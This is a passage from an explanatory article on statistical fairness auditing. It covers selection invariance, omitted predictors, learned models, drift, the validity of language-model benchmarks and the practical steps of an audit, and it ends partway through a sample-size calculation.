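### Equal treatment and unequal selection errors

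Borsboom and colleagues found a similar conflict in decisions. They call a person suitable if the person's level of the construct is above a threshold, and accepted if their test score is above a cutoff. A procedure has *selection invariance* if four rates are the same in every group: the true positive rate, the true negative rate, the positive predictive value (the share of accepted people who are suitable) and the negative predictive value (the share of rejected people who are unsuitable).

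Measurement invariance gives equally able people the same chance of acceptance, whatever their group. It does not make the four rates equal across groups, though several colleagues whom Borsboom and colleagues asked assumed it would. For example, suppose everyone in two groups is suitable, with a level of either 1 or 2 on the construct. The cutoff is 0, and scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. In both groups, the test wrongly rejects 16 percent of people at level 1 and 2 percent of people at level 2. But 80 percent of the lower group is at level 1, compared with 20 percent of the higher group. The test therefore rejects about 13 percent of suitable people in the lower group and 5 percent in the higher group.

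This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes when the subgroups are combined. Suitable members of the lower group are more often close to the cutoff, where a small error can change the decision.

Borsboom and colleagues proved that if the construct follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the group with the higher average has the higher true positive rate and positive predictive value, and the other group has the higher true negative rate and negative predictive value. They simulated selecting the top 5 or 25 percent of test takers from two equally large groups combined, whose averages differed by one standard deviation. The true positive rates differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, and with less reliable tests the positive predictive values differed by as much as 20 points.

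These results resemble the conflict between calibration and equal error rates that Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova described. Those papers compared scores with recorded outcomes, whereas Borsboom and colleagues judged decisions against the construct itself. An institution cannot observe the construct, so it cannot calculate these four rates directly.

### The correction and generalization

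*Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2023) corrected a backwards inequality in the part of the proof that deals with groups whose spreads differ. Under the condition described there, the true negative rate and the negative predictive value are higher in the group with the larger spread, not the smaller. This makes sense because unsuitable members of a more varied group tend to be further below the threshold, where the test seldom accepts anyone by mistake.

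The 2008 paper had also set the threshold for suitability at zero, supposedly without affecting the result. This made the ratio of a group's average to its standard deviation look important. The result actually depends on how far the average lies above the threshold, in the group's own standard deviations.

Heesen and Romeijn also showed that the conflict can arise when the construct is not normally distributed and the test has no straight-line relation to it. They assume that the chance of acceptance rises with the construct and is the same for equally able members of both groups. The construct can have any *log-concave* distribution, as long as its shape is the same in both groups and only the average and spread differ. Log-concave distributions have a single peak and tails that are not too heavy. They include the normal, uniform and exponential distributions, but not the heavy-tailed ones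 that economists often use for wealth.

If the spreads are equal, the higher group still has the higher positive predictive value, and the lower group has the higher negative predictive value. The true positive rates also differ unless the upper tail is exponential. With an exponential tail, suitable people are distributed above the threshold in the same way in both groups, so the test misclassifies the same proportion of them.

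If the groups' spreads are unequal, Heesen and Romeijn's theorems guarantee a difference in the true positive rate and positive predictive value, or in the true negative rate and negative predictive value. That is enough to rule out selection invariance, but it does not establish their broader claim that all four rates differ whenever the groups have different distributions.

### Omitted predictors

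An intercept difference can also arise because the regression leaves out something that affects the outcome. Suppose students' college marks depend on their test scores and on their years of advanced mathematics at school, with each year adding 2 marks at any score. Among students with equal scores, group A has taken 1.5 more years than group B on average. A regression on the test score alone shows an intercept difference of 3 marks, which disappears when the auditor adds years of mathematics. The intercept difference due to an omitted predictor equals the predictor's effect on the outcome multiplied by the average difference in that predictor between group members with equal scores.

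Adding a predictor can also create a difference. Suppose instead that students with equal scores earn equal marks in both groups, but group B has taken one more year of advanced mathematics. When the auditor adds that variable, group B's marks are 2 points lower than those of group A students with the same score and courses. The first regression showed no difference because the extra year of mathematics offset it. Lecturers may be marking group B down, or group B's schools may have taught mathematics badly.

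An imperfect measure of the missing predictor removes only part of the gap. Linn and Werts (1971), in *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement*, warned that researchers who adjust for other variables but ignore measurement error can reach false conclusions. If students reported their mathematics courses from memory, and the reports had a reliability of .7 among students in the same group with equal scores, 0.9 marks of the original 3-mark gap would remain, and an auditor could mistake that remainder for bias in the test.

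Adding a predictor can correct the predictions only if the institution uses it. If the college admits students on test scores alone, adding mathematics courses to the audit explains the error but does not correct any applicant's prediction. Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003), in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, raised the omitted variable problem for employers who use several predictors but had analyzed them one at a time. An audit should test the predictors in the combination the institution uses, as *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* did for college admissions.

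Counting applicants' mathematics courses in the admission rule would be a legitimate fix if the courses really prepare students for college and the records are equally accurate for both groups. But some applicants may have attended schools that offered no advanced mathematics. The new rule would predict their grades better while still penalizing them for not taking courses their schools didn't offer.

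Adding other predictors can hide bias. Suppose prejudiced supervisors give group B low ratings for both work and attitude. If an auditor adds the attitude rating as a predictor of the work rating, the intercept difference may vanish because both ratings contain the same prejudice. A variable that nearly duplicates group membership, such as a first language that few people outside group B speak, can have a similar effect. It in effect gives group B its own regression line, so the group term has nothing left to explain.

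Variables that arise after a decision cannot improve the decision rule, but they can help identify a remedy. Aguinis and Culpepper list academic advising and the difficulty of college courses among the omitted influences on grades. An admissions officer cannot know either when choosing students. But if group B's grades are low because its members get less advice, the college should improve their advising rather than change the test.

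### Whether prediction is enough

Some specialists would set measurement bias aside for any tool whose purpose is prediction. In another paper from 1971, on test bias, Linn and Werts wrote that a test's fairness depends on its use, and that they were considering its use in predicting a specific outcome. A lender, for example, wants to know who will repay and has no interest in measuring a construct called creditworthiness. On this view, an error caused by unreliable scores matters as much as any other, because the lender loses the same amount of money.

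This is a good reason to run Cleary's test, and it answers one of Borsboom and colleagues' objections. They argue that predictive bias is ambiguous because someone has to choose an outcome and a time to measure it. That choice is obvious for a lender making three-year loans but much less so for a college or an employer, and even a clear outcome may be biased or missing for some groups.

Their stronger objection is that anyone who defines test bias as predictive bias must accept tests that give equally able people different scores because of their group. This objection stands even if the test predicts well. A test that predicts without bias at one college may also fail to do so at another, because whether it passes Cleary's test depends partly on how far apart the groups' construct averages are. The earlier test, which scores group B 0.25 points too low, passes when those averages differ by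 1. At a college where they differ by only 0.5, it underpredicts group B by 0.1. This may be one reason why differential prediction varies from college to college.

The most direct way to correct the predictions is to use Kelley's formula to pull each score toward the average of the applicant's group. In the original example, a member of group B who scores 1 would get 0.8, and a member of group A with the same answers would keep the 1. The predictions would then be right for both groups, but members of group B would receive 0.2 less on average than equally able members of group A, so the unfairness would move from the predictions to the measurements. *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* reports a related problem with a popular statistical method that shrinks estimates of a construct toward an average. The resulting scores can violate measurement invariance even when every question satisfies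 it.

The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, would allow group information in a medical diagnosis but not in a competition for places. He argues, "Measurements must be as accurate as possible. Contests must be as fair as possible." Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they warn that if a contest ignores group membership, a larger share of the accepted members of the lower-scoring group will be unsuitable, and people who notice this may become prejudiced against the whole group.

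More reliable scores reduce both problems without treating anyone differently. If every applicant in the example took a second, equivalent test and the institution averaged the two scores, reliability would rise from .80 to .89 and the gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.11. Long tests are expensive, so Borsboom and colleagues suggest choosing questions that measure most precisely around the cutoff, where most wrong decisions occur.

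### Telling the explanations apart

An auditor who finds parallel lines can calculate how large a gap unreliability alone would produce. With a fair test, the difference in average scores equals the difference on the construct, so the expected gap is

observed slope × [(1 − r) / r] × difference in average scores

In the original example, this is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1, or 0.2, which matches the observed gap. In many real cases it will be too small to explain the whole gap. If the reliability is .90, the groups are one standard deviation apart on the construct, and the construct correlates .5 with grades, unreliability explains a gap of about 0.05 standard deviations in grades. If the observed gap is a third of a standard deviation, something else must account for the rest.

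The calculation needs the test's reliability in each group, estimated among the people the institution assesses. An auditor can estimate it by giving some of them a second version of the test on another day. Answers to individual questions from a single sitting are easier to obtain, but estimates based on them leave out errors that affect the whole test, such as those caused by illness, so they tend to be too high.

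The same formula can also cast doubt on a test that passes. When the test scores group B 0.25 points too low, the difference in average scores is 1.25 and the expected gap is 0.25, but the observed gap is zero. Bias in the test could be offsetting the effect of unreliability. Alternatively, the test could be fair, with the groups really differing by 1.25 on the construct and group B's outcomes being 0.25 higher than those of equally able members of group A. Both explanations predict the same average scores, average outcomes and regression lines, so a larger sample would not distinguish them. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded more generally that studies relying strictly on observed measures cannot usually establish whether measurement bias is present.

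Auditors can make more progress with several measures of the same construct. Culpepper and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance together, using the College Board's data from 176 colleges. For each comparison, they treated three SAT sections and high school grades as four measures of one general factor. Their method, *two-stage least squares*, predicts one measure from the others, then uses the predicted values instead of the actual scores in the regression. Random errors in one measure should be unrelated to errors in the others, so the predicted values leave out most of the error.

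Nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences were no longer significant after this correction. Unreliability may explain those cases, but the method also gives less precise estimates than ordinary regression, which makes any difference harder to detect. The rest remained significant, so unreliability probably doesn't fully explain the overprediction of Black and Hispanic students' grades.

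They also found signs of measurement bias in the SAT mathematics section, in 74.5 percent of the comparisons between Black and White students and 29.9 percent of those between Hispanic and White students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than White students with the same level of the general factor. The gap may reflect bias or a real difference in mathematics between students of equal overall academic ability. The result also depends on the assumption that at least one of the other measures is fair, just as a DIF analysis depends on its anchor items.

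Culpepper and colleagues suggest that this bias may help explain the observed intercept differences, which were more common where they detected the bias. But if the mathematics section scores Black students too low, it should reduce overprediction, because their grades would look better relative to their scores. The two findings may have occurred together partly because both are easier to detect in large groups of students.

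To separate the explanations, an auditor therefore needs several measures of the construct, including at least one with outside evidence of fairness, such as work samples graded by people who don't know the applicants' groups. The auditor also needs an outcome that is credible for both groups and a record of what other information was available when the decision was made. A lender that has kept only one score and one repayment record for each borrower can measure the gap but cannot tell whether it comes from the score, the outcome or missing information.

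## The assumption of a known, fixed construct, and learned models

An auditor who asks whether a tool measures two groups equally well supposes that the tool measures something in particular, and that it keeps measuring the same thing wherever and whenever people use it. This is reasonable for the clerks' test of numerical reasoning. For a model trained on records from several places, it needs checking part by part, because it combines four premises:

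1. Someone named the construct before anyone built the instrument.
2. The inputs are indicators of that construct, in the way that answers to arithmetic questions indicate numerical reasoning.
3. A score or a training label means the same thing in every source of data.
4. The instrument does not change between the audit and the decisions.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and ordinary tests do not always satisfy them either.

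### Naming the construct

The writers of the clerks' test chose to measure numerical reasoning, then wrote forty questions to measure it. The developers of a learned model often start with a column in a database, such as arrests or costs, and fit the model to that. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms blamed on automated decisions arise when an institution cares about something nobody can observe, records something observable in its place, and treats the two as the same. The documentation of COMPAS, for example, defines recidivism (reoffending) as a new arrest within two years.

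Measurement bias cannot be assessed until someone specifies the construct. Arrest records are an almost perfect label if COMPAS is supposed to measure the risk of arrest, but they may be biased against whichever group the police watch more closely if it is supposed to measure the risk of offending. A vendor could therefore eliminate measurement bias on paper by defining the construct as whatever the label records.

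An auditor can prevent this by taking the construct from the decision, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they judged a hospital's program by illness instead of cost. They named the construct after the program was built, but that did not matter. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence for *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and an auditor can look for all of them in a finished tool. One is agreement between the tool's scores and other measures of the same construct. As they point out, such agreement can be misleading, because COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that predict arrests, and all of these tools miss the same crimes.

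Test makers may also be less strict about constructs than the premise implies. According to *Values in Psychometrics* (Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova, 2021), psychometricians once thought of the variables behind test scores as real attributes of people, but now often treat them as convenient summaries of the data. *Psychometrika*, the field's main journal, published more than 15 articles on validity between 1940 and 1959, but only one original article and one book review on it between 2000 and 2019. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Psychometrika* concentrates on statistical models, and other psychology journals published hundreds of articles on validity in the later period.

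Developers who have specified only a label can still write down what it is supposed to represent. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend defining this explicitly, as a separate step from the technical work of measuring it. People affected by a tool can then argue about the definition without having to understand the model.

### Inputs that make up a risk

Suppose a lender's program predicts default from two features, a short credit history (s) and a fluctuating income (f). Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. In both groups, an applicant's true probability of default is

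0.1 + 0.2s + 0.2f

and the program outputs exactly that number. Half of group A has a short credit history and a tenth has a fluctuating income. In group B, a tenth has a short credit history and half has a fluctuating income. Within each group, the two features are independent, so having one makes the other neither more nor less likely.

| Features | True risk and score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
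|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 45% | 45% |
| Short credit history only | 0.3 | 45% | 5% |
| Fluctuating income only | 0.3 | 5% | 45% |
| Both | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

This program passes the usual measures. Every probability it predicts is correct, so it passes Cleary's test. Because the two groups have the same distribution of risk, it also satisfies independence and separation.

Suppose an auditor runs the feature comparison that Hutchinson and Mitchell suggested, matching applicants on the program's score. Among applicants who score 0.3, 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B have a short credit history. The odds ratio is 81, which is about 10 on the ETS delta scale, where the most severe category starts at 1.5. The auditor would flag both features even though the model is exactly correct.

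The comparison fails because numerical reasoning and default risk relate to their inputs in opposite ways. Numerical reasoning produces the answers to the clerks' test, so people who reason equally well should have the same chance of answering each question correctly. A short credit history is part of what makes up default risk rather than a result of it, and two applicants can have the same risk for different reasons. Psychometricians call inputs like the test answers *reflective* indicators and inputs like the credit history *formative* ones. Wallach and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask for a definition that explains whether a concept causes what people observe or is defined by it.

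Socioeconomic status, an example from Jacobs and Wallach, depends on income, wealth, education and occupation, so a rich artist who earns little may have the same status as a well-paid manager with no savings. Income is not a biased measure of status merely because artists earn less than managers of equal status.

The feature comparison also gives the same result whether the model is right or wrong. Suppose a short credit history really adds only 0.1 to the risk in group A, but the program still adds 0.2. Among applicants who score 0.3, the true default rate is now 21 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. Cleary's test would show this 9-percentage-point gap. The feature comparison uses only features and scores, neither of which has changed, so its result is still 90 percent against 10.

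To check a feature more directly, the auditor can regress the outcome on both features and let each coefficient differ by group. For the correct model, both coefficients are 0.2 in both groups. For the faulty model, the coefficient for a short credit history is 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B. This is Cleary's regression with the separate features in place of the score. This method is practical for a handful of inputs but not for the thousands that some models use.

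The best defense of the premise is that some inputs are indicators. Extraversion may make people talk more loudly, and good writers make fewer grammatical errors. The feature comparison is reasonable for such inputs. An auditor can also test whether inputs behave like indicators. If one construct produces them all, they should rise and fall together across the whole population but be nearly unrelated among people at the same level of the construct. The lender's features fail this test because they are unrelated within each group as a whole, while among applicants with a risk of 0.3, anyone who has one feature lacks the other. Passing would not prove that one construct produces the inputs, because they can also rise and fall together for another reason, such as where people live.

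### Records from more than one place

The same column heading can mean different things in different databases. Jacobs and Wallach cite research finding that men and women both exaggerate their heights on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. If a model were trained to predict height partly from clinic records and partly from dating profiles, its label would have two meanings, and the label's error would depend on sex.

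Differences between sources can also look like differences between groups. Suppose a program trained on records from two hospitals predicts which patients will need to return within 30 days. The table covers patients who all have the same score.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where group A's patients are | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Where group B's patients are | 20% | 80% | 100% |
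| Readmission rate, group A | 30% | 50% | 34% |
| Readmission rate, group B | 30% | 50% | 46% |

The rates in the last column are weighted averages, 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34 for group A and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46 for group B. Cleary's test on the combined records finds a gap of 12 percentage points, although patients at the same hospital have the same readmission rate regardless of group.

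A *multilevel* regression separates the two kinds of difference by giving each site its own starting point:

Y = b0 + u + b1X + b2G + b3XG + b4P + e

The new terms are u, how far the patient's hospital differs from the average hospital, and P, the share of the hospital's patients who belong to group B. The coefficient b2 is now the difference between groups at the same hospital (if the slopes are equal), and b4 measures how outcomes change with P. If the groups in the example are the same size, b2 is 0 and b4 is about 0.33, because the readmission rate rises by 20 percentage points as P rises from 20 to 80 percent. Estimating such a model would take many hospitals, not just two.

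An auditor who leaves out P can get a misleading answer. Multilevel models usually treat site differences as random and unrelated to anything else in the model. Here they are related to group, because most of group B goes to the hospital with more readmissions, so b2 can absorb part of the difference between the hospitals. The auditor can also let the group gap vary by site. Otherwise, a program that overpredicts for group B at one site and underpredicts for it at another may appear unbiased.

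Something like the hospital example has happened with college admission tests. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential prediction for disadvantaged students and schools*, studied students who graduated from New York City's public high schools in 2011 and enrolled in the City University of New York. After accounting for high school characteristics, they found no differential prediction by race or ethnicity among students from the same school. Overprediction of college grades was greater at schools with higher proportions of Black and Hispanic students. An earlier version of the study with the same title (Mbekeani, 2020) reports that this pattern was stronger when the predictors included high school test scores than when they included college admission test scores. One possible reason is that some schools prepare students for the high school tests in ways that raise scores more than later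 grades.

This result matters for interpreting the national SAT figures, which compare students without regard to the school they came from. It covers only one city and one university system, so other places may differ.

#### When the site is part of the harm

Adjusting for site can also hide an injustice. The hospital example is compatible with at least three explanations, and the multilevel regression gives the same coefficients for all of them:

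- Hospital 2 counts emergency visits as readmissions and hospital 1 does not. The label is then inconsistent, and the remedy is to record both hospitals' outcomes in the same way.
- Hospital 2's patients are sicker in some respect that the program does not use, and adding that information would improve its predictions.
- Hospital 2 has too few nurses to check on patients after they go home. Its patients get worse care, and 80 percent of group B are among them.

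If the last explanation is correct, an auditor's report of "no group difference within hospitals" is accurate but leaves out most of what matters to group B. The same is true if patients were sent to the two hospitals partly because of their group. Multilevel analysis shows where a difference lies, but the auditor then has to find out why the sites differ and how patients came to be at each one.

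The combined result is also true. If the groups are the same size and the program gives all these patients a 40 percent chance of readmission, it understates group B's risk by 6 points and overstates group A's by 6. A patient who misses follow-up care because of that error is harmed just as much if the error came from the hospital. The auditor should therefore report both the combined gap and the gap within sites.

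Adding the site to the prediction rule would correct these errors, but a person's score would then depend partly on their site. Everyone at hospital 2 would get a score of 50 percent, which helps them if a high score brings extra care. If the sites were police districts and the outcome were rearrest, everyone from the more heavily policed district would get a higher risk score. In college admissions, a rule that used Mbekeani and Koretz's result would predict lower grades for a strong student because of their school. ACT (2025), which sells an American admission test, warns that multilevel models for predicting college grades can unintentionally favor students from well-resourced schools.

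A learned model may predict separately for each site without anyone noticing, even if its developers never gave it a site variable. Postcodes, the type of scanner a hospital uses or the way its staff fill in forms can indicate where a record came from.

### Tests and models that change

The SAT is close to a fixed instrument, since every college receives scores from the same testing program, but its relation to grades still varies. In a 2016 study of 176 colleges, Aguinis and colleagues estimated the gap in first-year grades between students with the same SAT scores and high school grades, and how much that gap varies across colleges after allowing for chance differences between samples.

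| Comparison | Average gap in grade points | Standard deviation of the gap | Samples with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.15 | 0.05 | 81% |
| Black compared with White students | −0.19 | 0.09 | 62% |
| Hispanic compared with White students | −0.10 | 0.07 | 41% |

At one college, the equations for Black and White students in 2006 were nearly identical. At another, in 2007, Black students' grades were about half a grade point lower than those of White students with the same scores. Some of this contrast is due to chance, because a typical sample contained only about 120 Black students. Sample size, range restriction and similar artifacts explained all but about 29 percent of the variance between samples in the Black–White gap. The largest unexplained share for any coefficient was 34 percent, for the Black–White difference in the slope for high school grades.

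The gaps vary mainly in size, not direction. If the true gaps follow a bell curve with the averages and standard deviations in the table, then at about 98 percent of colleges Black students would earn lower grades, on average, than White students with the same scores. The same would be true of Hispanic students at about 92 percent of colleges. This helps reconcile the variation with the finding in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* that the familiar pattern holds across colleges. A college can expect its gaps to run in the usual direction but would need to measure their size itself.

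All these colleges used the same test, but a grade did not mean the same thing at each of them. Aguinis and colleagues suggest that colleges may differ in how hard their courses are, how leniently lecturers mark some students, and how well the college supports those students. Using the same test therefore does not guarantee that Cleary's regression will give the same result at every college.

#### Drift

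A learned model has the same problem over time. *Drift* is a change, after training, in the people a model scores or in the relation between its inputs and the outcome. PATTERN's growing overprediction for Black men is an example.

Drift can harm one group much more than another even if it affects every individual alike. Suppose the economy changes so that a short credit history now adds only 0.1 to anyone's risk, but the lender's program, which was exactly correct before, still adds 0.2. The program now overstates risk by an average of 5 percentage points in group A, where half of the applicants have a short history, and by 1 point in group B. Among applicants who score 0.3, the default rate is 21 percent in group A and 29 percent in group B, so the program fails Cleary's test by 8 points, although it passed every fairness test last year.

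The feature comparison wrongly flagged this model as biased, but it does show that the two groups reach the same score with different combinations of feature values. A change in the meaning of either feature will therefore affect the groups differently, and an auditor can use the comparison to decide which features to watch.

Inputs can also change meaning when people's behavior changes. Tay and colleagues mention a model that estimated flu cases from Google searches. If news coverage prompts healthy people to look up symptoms, the same number of searches no longer indicates the same amount of flu.

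#### Unstable scores

Jacobs and Wallach use *test–retest reliability* to mean that a score stays the same when neither the person nor the model has changed. Their example of unreliable scores is that of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A model that rated teachers by their students' test results gave him 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Their other example comes from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. Its software added up a claimant's wages over a month that began on the day of the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and the system then cut that person's benefit. The developers might have found the fault by moving the start of the month by a few days and comparing the results. If members of one group more often have jobs with irregular paydays,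 a fault like this would produce a group difference unrelated to income.

A score can change without error because the construct itself has changed. Jacobs and Wallach note, for example, that adults become shorter as they age. An auditor has to decide how quickly the construct could plausibly change, which is another reason to name it.

#### Retraining

Developers often respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data. The new version may correct the old one's errors, but it is a different instrument that the earlier audit does not cover. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the fairness results still hold. If group B makes up a tenth of the population and its average error rises by 4 points, a fall of less than half a point for everyone else would keep the overall average unchanged.

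Testing companies face a similar difficulty when they write a new form of a test, and they often link the forms by including some of the same questions in both. An auditor of a learned model can similarly keep a fixed set of past cases and score them with each version. If group B's scores fall by 3 points on average and group A's stay the same, the update has affected the groups differently. Because both versions score the same people, this comparison can detect much smaller changes than a comparison of two separate samples. But it shows only that the scores have changed, and to learn which version is right, the auditor needs outcomes recent enough to reflect current conditions.

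The fixed cases have the same weakness as anchor items. They no longer provide a stable comparison if their meaning has changed, for instance because short credit histories have become more common among reliable borrowers.

### General-purpose language models

All four premises fail for a general-purpose language model as a whole. A model that can grade essays, rank résumés and answer medical questions has no single outcome to predict. Its developer trains it on text from a very large number of sources, and its users decide afterward what it is for.

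Cleary's test can still be applied to one use of such a model. If an employer gives the model fixed instructions for rating résumés from 1 to 10, the ratings are scores that the employer can later compare with job performance in each group. The instrument is the combination of the model version, the instructions and the task. Changing the instructions creates a new instrument, as rewriting a test's questions would. A good result for résumés would not be evidence about essays, and Wallach and colleagues argue more generally that evidence of validity in one context has to be examined again in the next.

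Developers mostly evaluate models with *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. This reverses the roles in the earlier sections, because the model is now the test taker and the benchmark is the test. Some benchmarks are presented as measures of bias or safety, so a buyer might treat a good result as a substitute for an audit. The result can serve that purpose only if the benchmark measures what its name suggests.

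In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested or unclear. Only 53 percent offered evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design better captured what users intended. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Pairs of reviewers assessing the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

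Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups to show what a fuller definition would involve. An evaluator would first choose the groups, then list the linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease, and then have trained readers count these patterns in a model's output. A critic could object that the list omits common slurs, which is a specific complaint about the definition. The evaluator could then add the slurs without changing how the readers count.

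#### Do benchmarks with the same name agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of existing benchmarks by giving 56 of them to 53 language models. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. If the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, those for the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and those for different concepts should agree less.

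Many safety benchmarks with the same label ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with one another as closely as benchmarks of the same capability. Sometimes benchmarks that shared a format agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept.

They also applied item response theory to individual answers. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they tested whether held-out answers were better predicted by a model that gave each test taker a single ability or by one that gave each test taker a separate ability for each benchmark. Two benchmarks of the same concept should need only one ability. They caution that failing this check is a reason to look more closely at a benchmark but does not prove it invalid, because some concepts have several parts.

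The most relevant result for fairness is about BBQ, a set of questions about situations in which a reader might rely on stereotypes. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do, which suggests that a high score may reflect good reasoning more than a lack of bias.

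Another possible explanation is that better reasoning makes a model less likely to fall back on stereotypes. The other bias benchmarks may also be poor measures, and they cover different kinds of bias. The choice of models probably matters too, because the open ones ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Large models tend to do better than small ones at most tasks, so scores on almost any two benchmarks that depend on ability will rise together across such a range. Among models of similar size, the agreement between BBQ and reasoning benchmarks might be weaker. Even so, a buyer should not accept BBQ accuracy alone as evidence that a model treats groups equally.

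Comparing bias benchmarks with one another has the same limit as checking one risk tool against others. If every benchmark leaves out the same kind of bias, they may agree perfectly and all be wrong.

Other recent papers call for more psychometric methods. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that users need reliable estimates of what models can do, that benchmark scores are only a means to those estimates, and that evaluators should apply formal measurement models to the results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks developers to publish models' answers to individual questions as well as their total scores. Evaluators could use such data to run a DIF analysis that compares families of models. A question that had leaked into one company's training data would be easier for that company's models than for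 others with the same total score. But the analysis would miss a leak of the whole benchmark, just as it misses a bias that every question on a test shares.

Language models are also increasingly used as judges to grade the output of other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to this practice and separates random errors, which make grades unreliable, from systematic ones, which make them invalid. If an auditor uses a language model to produce labels, averaging several grades of the same essay reduces only the random errors.

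### What each check needs

Cleary's test doesn't need the first two premises, because it uses only a score, an outcome and a group. The lender can run it on a program with any number of features. The test needs an outcome that means the same thing for everyone and keeps that meaning long enough for the result to be useful. When records come from several sites, the result also depends on how the groups are distributed across them. If half of each group in the hospital example went to each hospital, the 12-point gap would disappear without any change to the program or the care.

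DIF needs a matching variable that the auditor can defend, and a learned model does not supply one automatically. Suppose the lender with the correct program refuses everyone with a score of 0.3 or more, which means everyone with at least one of the two features. An auditor who follows Suk and Han can compare these refusals among applicants who are equal on some legitimate attribute, and the choice of attribute decides the result:

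| Applicants matched on | Refused in group A | Refused in group B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No short credit history | 10% | 50% | Unfair to group B |
| No fluctuating income | 50% | 10% | Unfair to group A |
| True risk of 0.3 | 100% | 100% | No difference |

The statistics are correct in every row. Only the last row compares applicants with the same true risk, which is what matters to a lender, and the auditor can make that comparison only because the example states each applicant's true risk. In a real audit, someone would have to estimate it. If they used repayment records, the DIF analysis would depend on the same outcome data as Cleary's test. A fair outside assessment of each applicant's finances would avoid this dependence.

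A chatbot that gives advice on any subject may have neither a recorded outcome nor a defensible matching variable. Before auditing it, someone has to choose a particular use, such as advice on whether to see a doctor, and decide what a good result would be for the people who rely on it.

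## Carrying out an audit: data, sample sizes and legal requirements

Suppose a chain of twelve hospitals uses a program that predicts each patient's risk of having to return within 30 days. A nurse makes a home visit to any patient whose predicted risk is above 40 percent. The chain hires an outside examiner to check whether the program works equally well for groups A and B.

### The steps of an audit

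The examiner could work in this order:

1. Fix the use and the population. The examiner writes down the decision, the cutoff, the program's version and the patients it covers. If the hospitals later use the same scores to decide who leaves intensive care, they need another audit.
2. Justify the outcome. All twelve hospitals should count returns in the same way, and the records should include patients who went back to a different hospital. The home visits cause another problem. If they prevent some returns, the program will seem to overpredict risk above the cutoff, and if nurses reach more patients in group A, it will seem to overpredict more for that group. Records from before the visits began avoid this, as does a trial period in which the program runs but staff do not see the scores.
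3. Obtain each patient's group, preferably as the patient reported it, and count the missing answers.
4. Run Cleary's test on all the hospitals together, then run it again with a separate starting point for each hospital, and report both gaps.
5. Plot each group's average prediction error against the score, with margins of error, and mark the cutoff.
6. Decide whether a DIF method would add anything. If the outcome is doubtful, the examiner could compare who gets a visit among patients whom independent doctors judged equally ill. The examiner then needs evidence that the doctors judge both groups equally well.
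7. Repeat the analysis each time the developer updates the program.

The examiner should put these choices in a written plan before seeing any results. With several outcomes, groups and cutoffs to choose from, almost anyone could find a comparison that makes the program look good or bad.

Much of this work requires only the program's outputs, meaning its score for each patient, combined with the hospitals' own records.

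| Step | What the developer must supply | What the outputs and hospital records allow |
|---|---|---|
| Use and population | Intended use, version, and a list of patients in the training data | Checking who received a score and what happened next |
| Outcome | Exact definition of the training label | Comparing scores with any outcome the hospitals recorded |
| Group data | Nothing | Comparing scores and visit rates by group |
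| Cleary's test and error plot | Nothing further | The full analysis |
| DIF methods | Every patient's inputs, if the examiner compares features | Comparing visits among matched patients |
| Updates | Notice of each change, and old and new scores for a fixed set of patients | Noticing a sudden shift in scores, but not its cause |

The list of training patients matters because a learned model usually fits its training data better than new data. An examiner who tests the program on those patients will probably underestimate its errors.

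Keeping a model's workings secret therefore does not prevent Cleary's test, but finding the cause of a gap and correcting it are harder without the developer's help.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose 30 percent of patients return, and the examiner has records for 1,000 patients in group A and 200 in group B. A patient's prediction error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is about 3.5 percentage points for the difference between the groups' average errors:

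√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.035

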